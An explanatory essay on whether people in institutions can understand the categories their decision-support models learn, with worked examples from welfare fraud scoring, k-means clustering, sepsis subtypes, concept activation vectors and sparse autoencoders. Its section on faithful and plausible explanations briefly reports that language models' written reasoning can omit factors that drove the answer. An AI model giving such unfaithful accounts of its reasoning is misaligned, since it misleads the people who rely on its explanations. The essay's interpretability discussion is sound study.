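# How far people in institutions can understand the categories their decision-support models learn

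## What are a model's learned categories, and who has to understand them?

A decision-support model is a computer model whose output (a score, a label, a ranking or a passage of text) informs a decision that a person makes. Benefits offices use these models to choose which claims to check, banks use them to judge loan applications, and hospitals, police forces and child-protection agencies use them to rank people or places by risk. Many of the models learn from records of past cases to sort people into groups that no official defined. Staff are accountable for the decisions they make using the output, so it matters how well they can understand those groups.

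### One application, from record to decision

In an invented example, Ms Meyer applies to a benefits office for income support. The office uses a model to help catch faulty applications before it pays. The model receives fifteen recorded items about her, called input variables, including the date of her last move, the number of adults registered at her address and the number of documents missing from her file.

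The developers trained the model on several thousand old applications. Each file records whether an investigator marked it as worth investigating. The model learns to predict this mark, which is called the target. The mark is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for whether the office overpaid someone, which is what it cares about.

The model, here a small neural network, computes a few dozen intermediate numbers from the fifteen inputs and uses them to produce the score. Each is a weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a simple nonlinear function. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores fit the old marks better, and some of the intermediate numbers come to respond to particular combinations of inputs. Suppose one of them is high for applicants who moved in the past six months, share an address with several other adults and have a gap in their bank statements. Nobody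 at the office asked for this grouping. A grouping or pattern like this, which the model formed from data and uses in its output, is called a learned category, whether or not anyone has named it. An official who reads the twenty applications with the highest values might call it "people sleeping on friends' sofas", while a colleague reading the same files might call it "undeclared households". Both names fit the files, but the choice could affect whether the office calls the housing team or opens a fraud inquiry.

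Ms Meyer's value is high, and her final score is 0.61. The office sends every application that scores above 0.56 to an investigator, who may close the file, phone the applicant or ask for bank statements. The investigator decides what to do, but only for applications above that threshold.

The invented model closely resembles a real one. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a journalistic investigation for which the city handed over its code, describes a model with fifteen input variables and a cut-off of 0.56. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, which lists the model as "Smart Check", an employee checks the flagged applications. Amsterdam took the model's target labels from past investigations and admitted that they were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation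 worthy", while the city's ordinary screening flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. The city piloted the model from June to August 2023 and shelved it that November, after the pilot had mostly led to more investigations.

### The kinds of model in use

Institutions in 2026 use both old and new techniques. A regression score is the sum of the input variables, each multiplied by a weight. A tree ensemble combines many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the case. Neural networks compute layers of intermediate numbers, as in Ms Meyer's case, and can also take in images and free text. A language model is a neural network that produces text and was trained on very large amounts of it.

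The clearest recent evidence on which models institutions use comes from banks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks. Decision-tree models dominated in both credit scoring and fraud detection, while neural networks appeared mainly in fraud detection. None of the banks used generative AI, which includes language models, for either task. Those that discussed credit scoring gave development time, cost and trustworthiness as reasons, according to the report's annex, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (ECB Banking Supervision, 2025). Banks often keep older scoring tools in use alongside new ones. The sample is small and the banks reported on their own practices, so the pattern may not hold for the whole sector.

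Public agencies are harder to survey. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to identify child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports the department's estimate that the project keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. In the United States, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes chatbots that answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. States are also spending millions of dollars on untested systems that scan food-assistance applications for mistakes, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *Freedom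 at Work* (2022) gives an example involving images. Uber's identity-check software compares a driver's selfie with the photo on file and passes any mismatch to a paid worker, who judges whether the two pictures show the same person.

The kind of model determines where its learned categories are. A regression score has little more than the set of cases above the cut-off. In a tree ensemble, every branch ends in a small group, such as "moved recently and has a document missing", and hundreds of these groups overlap. A neural network's categories are in the unlabelled numbers it computes between input and output.

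### Why a model can be hard to understand

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity that even experts can't understand. The distinction is useful because each source needs a different remedy.

Some models are opaque because the people who know how they work keep it secret. The DWP is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department keeps some of the criteria confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system. This reason has some merit, since a dishonest claimant who knew the criteria could tailor the paperwork to them. But the secrecy seems to go well beyond what that reason supports. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights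 at Risk* found that the department withheld even the names of programming languages, and it is hard to see how those would help anyone cheat. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity, as Amsterdam showed when it released its documents and code on request.

Disclosing a model doesn't help people who can't understand what is disclosed. A caseworker who can see the full code of a tree ensemble still needs training, or a colleague who can explain it. Institutions that own a model can lack the expertise too. Some of the banks that Singh and colleagues describe bring in outside experts to work out how the input variables affect the result.

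Complexity is the hard case, which Vredenburgh explains by comparison with the natural sciences. Scientists make complicated systems understandable by keeping the few variables that explain them and leaving out the rest. This fails for a model that links thousands of variables through a nonlinear function, because no small subset accounts for the result. Even where a simple equation can be found, it describes correlations without explaining why the inputs and the outcome go together. She adds that this kind of opacity depends on human psychology and the state of computer science, so it can shrink as researchers find better ways to simplify. Some of the banks in the ECB Banking Supervision workshops could name the risk drivers behind an output but could not describe the detailed decision process.

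A simple model would seem to solve the problem, but for the person at the desk it often does not. Suppose the benefits office replaces its neural network with a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −1.2 + 0.9 × (moved in the past six months) + 0.5 × (missing documents) + 0.25 × (earlier applications)

Ms Meyer has moved recently, which counts as 1, and has one missing document and one earlier application. Her *z* is 0.45 and her score is again 0.61. Anyone can check this on a pocket calculator, but the investigator's screen shows only the score. The investigator cannot tell that Ms Meyer would score 0.49 if she supplied the missing document, or 0.55, just under the cut-off, if she had no earlier application.

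If the office shows her the formula, she still has to learn that the weight 0.9 is not a probability and that its effect on the score depends on everything else in the sum. Even a statistician cannot tell from the formula why an earlier application raises the score. People who reapply may make more mistakes, or past investigators may have been quicker to mark a familiar name, and the formula would look the same in either case.

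### Which cases, why, and what for

Understanding a learned category can mean knowing which cases belong to it, why the model uses it, or what it is for. A person can know any one of these without knowing the other two.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) offers a precise test of whether someone understands which cases a model's category covers. It treats a concept as a description together with the set of cases that satisfy it, each determining the other. A model is then interpretable for a given user if two procedures give the same answer. In the first, the model computes its output and someone translates that output into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the inputs into the user's terms and the user works out the answer herself. An investigator who can read Ms Meyer's record, or any other possible record, and correctly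 predict whether the model will flag it understands the model completely in this sense. If she can do this for most records, she understands it in part. A model may therefore be interpretable for a developer but not for an investigator. Nobody can run the full test on a sizeable model, because there are too many possible records. Fifteen yes-or-no inputs allow 32,768 different records, and a hundred allow about 10^30, so in practice people judge from samples.

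The reasons a model uses a category lie in the training data and in how the target was recorded. Knowing exactly which cases fall into the category does not explain why the model uses it. In Amsterdam, part of the explanation may lie in the habits of the caseworkers who labelled the old files.

A category's purpose depends on the institution, and sometimes a single rule can reveal it. Vredenburgh gives the example of Indiana, where the state automated its welfare system and denied applications doubled to over one million in three years. The system labelled any error in an applicant's paperwork "failure to cooperate", and benefits stopped within a month. Anyone who knows that rule has reason to suspect that the system served to police and punish poor residents, whatever its designers intended. This kind of knowledge is called functional transparency. It covers the rules that connect inputs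 to outputs, but not the code or each computation.

A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge and lack another, as a case from Rotterdam shows. The city used a model to rank welfare recipients and investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest scores each year. A caseworker might note that a client showed signs of low self-esteem, meaning that the client was vulnerable. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model treated such a comment as grounds for suspicion. The caseworker who wrote the comment knew which clients it applied to but could still be wrong about how the model used it.

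What people need to understand about a category depends on their job. An investigator mainly needs to know which cases the category picks out and which facts put this case there. Suppose she learns that Ms Meyer moved because of a fire in her building. The fire is a good reason to discount the score, but only if the recent move raised it. She also needs to know the category's purpose so that she can tell an error worth pursuing from a technicality. She can manage without the statistical history of each weight.

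Her supervisor sets the cut-off and is responsible for the workload, so has to know what kinds of cases arrive in large numbers and whether the target matches the office's aim. Lighthouse Reports suggests that Amsterdam's cut-off was too low for the pilot, which no investigator could have spotted from a single file.

Auditors need to know why a model flags people more than anyone else does, but they usually start by counting how many it flags in each group. In one of the city's comparisons, Amsterdam's original model flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch ones, although none of its fifteen inputs explicitly recorded a characteristic that discrimination law protects. An auditor can find such a gap without understanding the model's computations, but needs access to the training data and labels to explain it. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual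 records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

The person a decision is about needs to know what the review is for and which facts about her counted, so that she can correct any that are wrong. Most people under review may have nothing to correct. IBTimes UK quotes research from the Administrative Fairness Lab that found only 21 percent of the DWP's targeted reviews identify a payment error. Vredenburgh argues that knowing the purpose is sometimes enough, since a defendant gains nothing from learning how an algorithm set the bail amount if access to money should not decide who stays in jail. That seems right when the whole practice is objectionable. Knowing the purpose helps Ms Meyer less, since she may accept that the office should check applications and still want to know why it is checking hers.

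### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most of these people will never inspect a model directly, but will read an explanation of its output. An explanation can be good in two different ways, and Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its output.

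Suppose the benefits office adds a language model, trained on investigators' old notes, that writes a one-sentence explanation beside each score. For Ms Meyer it writes that her declared income varies from month to month. Any investigator would accept this, because irregular income is a well-known source of errors. But the formula doesn't use income, so changing every income figure in her file would leave the score at 0.61. The explanation is plausible but wholly unfaithful to how the score was calculated. A faithful one would cite the recent move, the missing document and the earlier application, but it might well be less convincing to an investigator, who may not see why an earlier application is relevant.

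The unfaithful sentence does more harm than a blank space would, because it leads the investigator to examine the income instead of the real grounds for the score. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation he takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation. In medicine, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that a doctor who accepts such an explanation without checking it may give the wrong treatment.

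The danger is greatest with language models, which write fluently about their own answers. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that their written reasoning can omit factors that affected the answer, and that models can learn to produce irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly.

In Ms Meyer's case, looking at the formula is enough to see that the explanation is false. Researchers can't check a large neural network this way, so they have to rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, so their results can change with the task and the model. It describes measuring faithfulness as still an open problem.

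## How does a model form categories that nobody defined?

The neural network in Ms Meyer's case formed its categories while learning to predict investigators' old marks. An algorithm can also group cases without marks to predict or names for the groups, which computer scientists call unsupervised learning. A benefits office might use it to find out what kinds of client it has, and a hospital might use it to look for subtypes of a disease. The algorithm groups cases that are close to each other by some measure of distance, and each group is a cluster.

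### Grouping cases by distance

A standard method, k-means, divides the cases into k clusters, where k is a number the analyst picks. Each case is a point whose coordinates are its input variables. The centre of a cluster is the average of its members, and the best division is the one with the smallest value of

S = sum over all cases of (distance from the case to the centre of its cluster)²

The algorithm begins with k provisional centres, often k cases picked at random. It assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats both steps until no case changes cluster. Neither step can increase S, so the algorithm always stops, but it may not find the best division.

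Suppose the benefits office wants two clusters and knows how many months each of four clients has been unemployed and how many earlier contacts each has had with the office. The clients are A (2, 1), B (3, 9), C (20, 2) and D (21, 10). If the algorithm starts with A and C as centres, B joins A because its squared distance is 65 to A and 338 to C. D joins C because it is closer to C than to A. The centres move to (2.5, 5) and (20.5, 6), no client changes cluster, and the algorithm stops. Every client is now half a month and four contacts from its cluster's centre, a squared distance of 0.25 + 16 = 16.25, so S is 65. Officials would probably call these clusters the short-term and the long-term unemployed.

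Now suppose a colleague enters unemployment in years instead of months. The clients are the same, but differences in unemployment shrink by a factor of 12 and their squares by a factor of 144. The best division now puts A with C and B with D, and officials would call the clusters "few contacts" and "many contacts".

| Division | S, in months | S, in years | S, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 65 | about 64 | 3.95 |
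| {A, C} and {B, D} | 325 | 3.25 | 4.05 |

Analysts usually try to keep the choice of units from deciding the groups by standardising, which means rescaling every variable to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For these four clients, the two divisions then score almost equally well, and adding a fifth client could change the result. Standardising also requires a judgement that a typical difference in months should count as much as a typical difference in contacts, and nothing in the clients' files can show whether that is right. The analyst therefore helps to make the category, but only within limits set by the data. For example, no choice of units would make k-means pair A with D and B with C, because those two pairs have the same centre.

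The result also depends on the starting centres. With unemployment measured in months, if the algorithm starts from A and B, it groups C with A and D with B, then stops with S at 325, five times the best value. Analysts therefore run it from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest S.

They also have to pick k, and k-means returns k clusters even when the cases form one even cloud. Statistical scores give some guidance. *Deciphering the impact of sepsis phenotypes on improving clinical outcome predictions* (2025), a study of critically ill patients in China, tried every k from 2 to 8 and chose 3, based partly on the silhouette score, which compares how close cases are to their own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. Three clusters scored highest, but only 0.26 on a scale where 1 means cleanly separated clusters, so the groups were far from distinct. Two clinical experts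 then reviewed the result and agreed that 3 was appropriate.

### From a group to a score

A cluster affects a decision once a predictor uses it as an input. Suppose the benefits office adds a variable to its formula that is 1 for members of cluster 2 and 0 for everyone else, and training gives it a weight of 0.5. Client B's other details give him a *z* of 0.20 and a score of 0.55, just under the cut-off of 0.56. If the analyst worked in months, cluster 2 contains C and D, so B's score stays at 0.55 and the office pays him without a check. If the analyst worked in years, cluster 2 contains B and D, so B's *z* rises to 0.70 and his score to 0.67, and the office sends his file to an investigator.

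The investigator sees only the 0.67. Adding "cluster 2" to her screen would hardly help, because the label means nothing until someone reads the members' files and guesses what they have in common.

Free text and images have no columns for measuring the distance between items, so a neural network first turns each note or picture into an embedding, a list of numbers. Similar items tend to get similar lists. The numbers have no labels, and finding parts that people can name requires special tools such as sparse autoencoders. An analyst can cluster the embeddings or pass them directly to a predictor.

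*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that turns embeddings into categories and then uses those categories as inputs. The designers fix the number of categories, for example 30 for a collection of everyday pictures, but define none of them. For each category, the network computes an embedding of the picture and compares it with a reference list of numbers that it learned in training. The comparison gives a probability that the category is present, which the network then converts to a yes or no. The picture's score for a class such as "turtle" is the sum of the weights of the categories that are present. The network computes new weights for each picture, so a user can know that a category is present without knowing how much it counted.

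De Santis and colleagues could name many of the categories by looking at the pictures that activated each one most strongly. Some are groups that a person might well have chosen, such as flowers or people. Another contains objects on a white background, and the model used it, together with a category for rats' heads, to recognise a rat. A white background may be a good clue in that collection of pictures, but it isn't part of what people mean by a rat. In a picture that the model correctly labelled as a turtle, the category for trucks was also active and counted against "turtle".

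### Four kinds of sepsis

Medical professionals have tried to name and reuse clusters of patients with sepsis, an abnormal immune response to infection that damages the organs. These patients differ widely, which may be one reason so many new treatments have failed. In *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) looked for subtypes, or phenotypes, in 20,189 cases from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2012.

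The researchers chose 29 variables, including age, heart rate, temperature and blood tests, and took each patient's most abnormal value for each variable from the first six hours in hospital. They put skewed variables on a logarithmic scale and filled in missing values with statistical estimates. They then repeatedly ran k-means clustering on random parts of the data and recorded how often each pair of patients ended up in the same cluster. Four clusters separated well, and adding a fifth or sixth brought little statistical improvement.

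The researchers called the clusters α, β, γ and δ, and described each by the variables whose averages stood out in it. Patients in α had the fewest abnormal test results. Those in β were older, with more chronic illness and kidney trouble. Those in γ had more inflammation and higher temperatures. The δ patients had low blood pressure, signs of liver damage and high lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness. Within 28 days, 5 percent of the α patients had died, 13 percent of β, 24 percent of γ and 40 percent of δ.

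These are descriptions of averages. A doctor who reads "older, with kidney trouble" cannot tell from that whether her patient belongs to β, because membership depends on the distance to four centres across all 29 variables at once. She also cannot identify the cluster from familiar groupings such as severity or site of infection. All four clusters contained patients at every level of a standard severity score, and in the clinical trial where the researchers could check infection site, each cluster included infections from many parts of the body.

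The clusters could matter for treatment. Seymour and colleagues used data from a trial of early, intensive treatment for septic shock, which had found no benefit, to simulate the trial with different mixtures of patients. When α patients were the majority, the chance of the trial showing a benefit rose from 0 to 35 percent. When δ patients made up half, the chance of it showing harm was over 60 percent.

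The researchers warned that people had chosen the time window, the variables, the rescaling and the number of clusters, and that these choices could alter the result. They tested some of them and found similar groups with a 12-hour window, with a different statistical method, and in later patients from the same hospitals. But the death rates changed in those later patients. In 2013 and 2014, 28-day mortality was 9 percent in α, 11 percent in β, 9 percent in γ and 29 percent in δ, so γ was no longer deadlier than α.

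### Whether the names held

Seven years later, Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026) published the most direct replication, *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*. They repeated the procedure as closely as they could on 48,246 hospital visits in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They sorted each patient twice, once by the nearest of the four Pennsylvanian cluster centres and once by the nearest of four computed from data from the patient's own city. Agreement between the two sortings, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for complete agreement), was 0.32 in Stockholm, 0.37 in Oslo and 0.40 in Oxford.

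The new clusters also looked different from the originals. In both Oxford and Stockholm, the cluster closest to γ consisted of younger patients with low blood counts, whereas the original γ had stood out for inflammation. The Oslo cluster closest to δ contained younger patients with reduced consciousness. When the researchers sorted the Stockholm patients using the cluster centres from each of the four places, all four results agreed for only 41 percent of the patients.

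Part of the mismatch may come from the replication, which fixed k at 4 without testing other values and used the closest available substitutes for two of the original blood measurements. Missing data are a problem in both studies, and Yoon and colleagues counted 12 variables in the Pennsylvania data with more than half of their values missing. Patients may also reach hospital at different stages of the illness in different countries. Each of these is a reason to doubt that the four groups are fixed types of sepsis that any hospital would find.

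*Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis* reached a similar conclusion in 2025. In its three Dutch intensive-care cohorts, the α subtype made up 2 to 6 percent of patients and β 1 to 5 percent, compared with 33 and 27 percent in Pennsylvania. Fewer patients in these milder subtypes would be expected, because intensive-care patients are sicker. But clustering two of the study's four cohorts again, one Dutch and one American, produced groups that overlapped only moderately with the original subtypes.

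Edathadathil, Gutjahr and colleagues (2026), in *Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort*, clustered 1,009 patients at a single hospital in southern India and also chose four groups. They matched each group to one of the original four by overall distance and named them i-Alpha, i-Beta, i-Gamma and i-Delta. This kind of matching assigns all four names even if no pair is close. In Pennsylvania, 2 percent of patients in α, the mildest group, died in hospital, but 32 percent of i-Alpha patients died.

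| Deaths in hospital, percent | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania (Seymour and colleagues) | 2 | 5 | 15 | 32 |
| Stockholm, original centres (Yoon and colleagues) | 5 | 13 | 19 | 33 |
| Oxford, original centres (Yoon and colleagues) | 7 | 14 | 12 | 21 |
| Oslo, original centres (Yoon and colleagues) | 10 | 19 | 18 | 44 |
| Southern India, new clusters (Edathadathil and colleagues) | 32 | 34 | 16 | 27 |

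The Indian study used different variables and an older definition of sepsis, so a close match was unlikely. This makes the shared names more misleading, because a doctor who has read the American paper would assume i-Alpha was the safe group. Even within the Indian data, one cluster was unstable. Edathadathil and colleagues repeated the clustering on 1,000 random resamples of their patients and scored how much of each cluster reappeared, from 0 to 1. The score was 0.90 for i-Delta but 0.50 for i-Gamma, the largest group.

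The name δ has held up best. When researchers applied the original cluster centres in three European cities, the δ patients died most often in all three. But Yoon and colleagues point out that almost any division based on such variables would yield groups with different death rates, so this is weaker support than it seems. The differences also sometimes disappear. *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* (2025) sorted the patients of a large trial into the four groups and found no difference between them in long-term mortality.

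A further problem in other attempts to group sepsis patients is that patients change groups. Boussina, Wardi and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering for the Development and External Validation of Dynamic Sepsis Phenotypes*, clustered patients by a neural network's embeddings, and 48 percent changed groups within six hours of arrival. Rademaker, van Amstel and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal robustness of biomarker-based classification algorithms for sepsis*, measured 30 immune markers in 345 patients every eight hours. At each new measurement, any given patient no longer shared a group with about a third of the patients previously grouped with them. These changes may reflect real changes in the illness, but a doctor who chose a treatment based on a patient's group might have to revise it within hours.

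Three teams divided sepsis patients by gene activity, and each produced a different classification. For *A consensus blood transcriptomic framework for sepsis* (2025), each team used its own method to classify the same 1,122 patients, and the project then arrived at three consensus subtypes.

Despite doubts about the original groups, other researchers have been slow to change how they describe them. A 2023 trial protocol, *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis*, calls them "previously validated" and plans to test whether γ and δ patients benefit more from a package of first-hour treatments. *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis* (2026), a review, says groups of this type have "strong interpretability" because they use data that clinicians know well. That seems too generous, because a doctor can be familiar with all 29 variables and still be unable to work out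 which cluster a patient belongs to.

In *The use of logic for machine learning models in sepsis*, the original team (Lavage, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reduced δ to a simple rule. It assigns a patient to δ if AST, a liver enzyme, is at least 50 and either lactate is at least 2.2 or troponin, a marker of heart damage, is at least 0.11. In later patients from the same hospitals, the rule identified 94 percent of δ cases and correctly excluded 61 percent of the others. But because δ is uncommon, only 28 percent of the patients it selects are δ. Out of 1,000 patients, about 139 belong to δ, and the rule would select 131 of them along with some 336 others.

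The Dutch researchers wrote a three-variable rule for the same group, using AST, lactate and bicarbonate. A doctor can understand either rule completely, but that gives her only a rough understanding of the cluster. Whether δ matches anything that medicine should treat as one condition is a separate question of construct validity.

### Whether people can see what unites a group

Even a stable cluster may make no sense to the people who have to work with it. The intruder test measures whether it does. An experimenter shows someone several members of the cluster and one outsider, and asks which item doesn't belong. Someone guessing among five items will be right one time in five, so a higher success rate suggests that people see something the members share.

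In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Jonathan Chang and colleagues applied the test to topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. In a benefits office's letters, one topic might contain "rent", "landlord", "tenant", "deposit" and "lease". If "dentist" were added, most readers would quickly spot it as the intruder. They found that the models that best predicted unseen text did not have the topics people understood best, and sometimes their topics were harder to understand. A model can improve its predictions by using any regularity in how words occur, including regularities that no reader would recognise as a subject.

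In a hospital, such a topic could influence a risk score. He and colleagues (2025), in *Frontiers in Immunology*, give the example of a topic built from administrative phrases such as "bed transfer" and "discharge planning". Correlations in the training data could make this topic seem to predict sepsis, although it has no direct connection with the illness.

Newer evidence on images is more encouraging. De Santis and colleagues asked 72 people 18 questions each, half about the researchers' new model and half about an older unsupervised one. Participants looked for the intruder among five pictures, chose a picture to complete a set of four, or named what a set had in common in one or two words. With the new model's categories, accuracy was up to 25 percent higher at finding the intruder and up to 64 percent higher at completing the set. Participants also gave more similar names to the sets.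 These are the largest gains over a single rival model, and such gains are possible even if many people still fail. The participants were mostly in their twenties and judged pictures from public research collections, so the results are weak evidence of how well a caseworker would do with client files.

The new model was also more accurate than the older one, which shows that understandable categories need not make a model less accurate. But a model's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how understandable its categories are, as the same paper's results on photographs of skin lesions show. The researchers had each model sort the photographs into four broad kinds, and scored from 0 to 1 how well its learned categories matched 14 lesion types that specialists already use. The new model sorted 82 percent of the photographs correctly and scored 0.58 for the match. Another model, ProtoPNet, was just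 as accurate but scored only 0.16. A third also scored 0.58 but sorted just 46 percent of the photographs correctly. An institution that tests only a model's accuracy therefore learns little about whether its staff will recognise the categories.

A correct answer on the intruder test doesn't show which feature the model used. In a sample question from the study, the odd picture out is the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat, so someone who notices either feature gets it right. The two officials who read Ms Meyer's cluster as "people sleeping on friends' sofas" and as "undeclared households" would have the same problem. Given four files from the cluster and one from a homeowner who has not moved in years, both would pick out the homeowner, and each would take that as proof that their own name for the cluster was right.

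## Can the categories inside a neural network be found and named?

The two officials who disagree about Ms Meyer's category have only read case files. An analyst could also examine the numbers that the network computes between its inputs and its score. She could start with a human concept, such as "sleeping on friends' sofas", and test whether the network represents it. Or she could split the network's numbers into units first and then try to name them.

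### Testing for a concept people already have

Suppose the housing team knows that 100 past applicants were sleeping on friends' sofas. The analyst runs their files through the network, along with 100 files from other applicants, and records the intermediate numbers for each applicant, which together are called the applicant's embedding. She then fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers that should be positive for the sofa sleepers and negative for everyone else. If the probe also sorts new files correctly, the embedding contains enough information to identify sofa sleepers.

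A network can learn human concepts without human examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between the concepts that chess players use and the numbers inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

But a probe can succeed on information that has no effect on the output. Ms Meyer's embedding may allow a good guess at her age even if age makes no difference to her score. Concept activation vectors, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced, address this problem. The analyst finds the direction *v*, of length 1, that separates the embeddings of the sofa sleepers from the others. She then works out how fast the output changes when she moves an embedding a tiny distance along *v*:

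S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the embedding of case x. The rest of the network, h, turns that embedding into *z*, the sum used to compute the score. The gradient ∇h lists how strongly each number in the embedding affects *z*. S is the network's sensitivity to the concept in that case.

Suppose for simplicity that the embedding has only two numbers and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for Ms Meyer is (0.5, 0.25), S is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Moving her embedding by 0.1 towards "sleeping on friends' sofas" would raise *z* by about 0.05 and her score from 0.61 to 0.62. If the gradient were (0.8, −0.6), S would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The probe would work just as well, but a small step towards the concept would leave the score unchanged.

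To describe a whole class of cases, the analyst computes the share of them for which S is positive, a formula given in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). If S is positive for 150 of 200 flagged applications, the share is 0.75. This share does not measure the size of the effect, which could be tiny in all 150. Even a large S is hard to interpret, because it shows how closely the gradient lines up with the concept but not how much the concept contributed to the decision (*Best of both worlds*, 2021).

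The results can also be unstable. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), small changes in the example files can shift a concept's score substantially, and neighbouring layers of the same network often give inconsistent scores. Using more random comparison examples reduces part of this instability. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of these examples, so four times as many examples roughly halve the typical deviation.

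*ICON decomposition* also describes a weakness that more examples can't remove. A concept's score absorbs the effects of whatever is correlated with it. People who sleep on friends' sofas, for example, have usually moved recently. If the network responds only to recent moves, "sleeping on friends' sofas" will still get a high score, and "undeclared households" may well get one too. The test could therefore confirm both officials' names for Ms Meyer's category. It also can't reveal a category that nobody thought to test for.

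### Splitting an embedding into units

Reading the intermediate numbers one at a time rarely works, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposed explanation, which is that a network represents more features than it has numbers by giving each feature its own direction in the embedding. The features seldom interfere with each other because only a few are present in any one case.

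A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites an embedding *x* as a combination of a few active units, called latents, and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)  (encoder)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec  (decoder)

loss = average of [‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁]

The list *z* holds the values of the latents and is unrelated to the *z* in the benefits formula. The autoencoder learns the tables of weights W and the offsets b, and f sets negative values to zero. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt embedding. The second part is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by λ, a number the analyst picks. A higher λ pushes the autoencoder to use fewer latents but makes the rebuilt embedding less accurate.

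For example, an autoencoder whose three latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the embedding (3, 4) exactly in two ways. It can set the first latent to 3 and the second to 4, or set only the third to 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single latent, so training favours the single latent. The penalty determines this choice, because the embedding is equally consistent with both descriptions.

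### Naming a latent and testing the name

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that applies sparse autoencoders to data from 41,628 hospital patients who had abdominal CT scans. The data include the scans, the radiologists' written reports and laboratory measurements. Three existing networks turn these into embeddings of 2,048, 4,096 and 768 numbers, and the researchers trained one sparse autoencoder for each kind of data.

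Glyph keeps the 40 highest-scoring latents for each patient and sets the rest to zero, rather than using a penalty term. It is also trained to rebuild the embedding from the first 128 latents alone, then from the first 512, and so on up to 8,192. This pushes broad patterns into the early latents and finer ones into the later ones. The result was 4,285 latents, of which 3,315 came from reports, 343 from scans and 627 from laboratory data. A patient can activate dozens of latents at once, whereas k-means assigns each patient to a single cluster.

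To name a latent, Glyph randomly picks 20 patients with high values and 20 with values at or near zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, receives the data for both groups and writes one sentence about what distinguishes the first. To test the sentence, the model uses it to classify 40 new patients in shuffled order, and is told that half of them belong to the high-value group. Holland and colleagues count a latent as interpretable if the model classifies at least 75 percent of the patients correctly.

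Someone guessing would get 30 out of 40 right only once or twice in a thousand attempts, so a name that passes does help identify which patients activate the latent. But it may still be wrong for a quarter of the patients. Because the comparison patients are chosen at random, two rival names for the same latent can also both pass, as in the intruder test. Holland and colleagues suggest adding comparisons with similar patients who do not activate the latent.

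*Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* (Claye, Marschall and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to study networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. For a cell in which a latent has a high value, the method finds the most similar cells in which that latent is zero. It copies the activity of one gene at a time from those cells into the original cell and records how far the latent falls. The latent depends on the genes that cause the largest falls.

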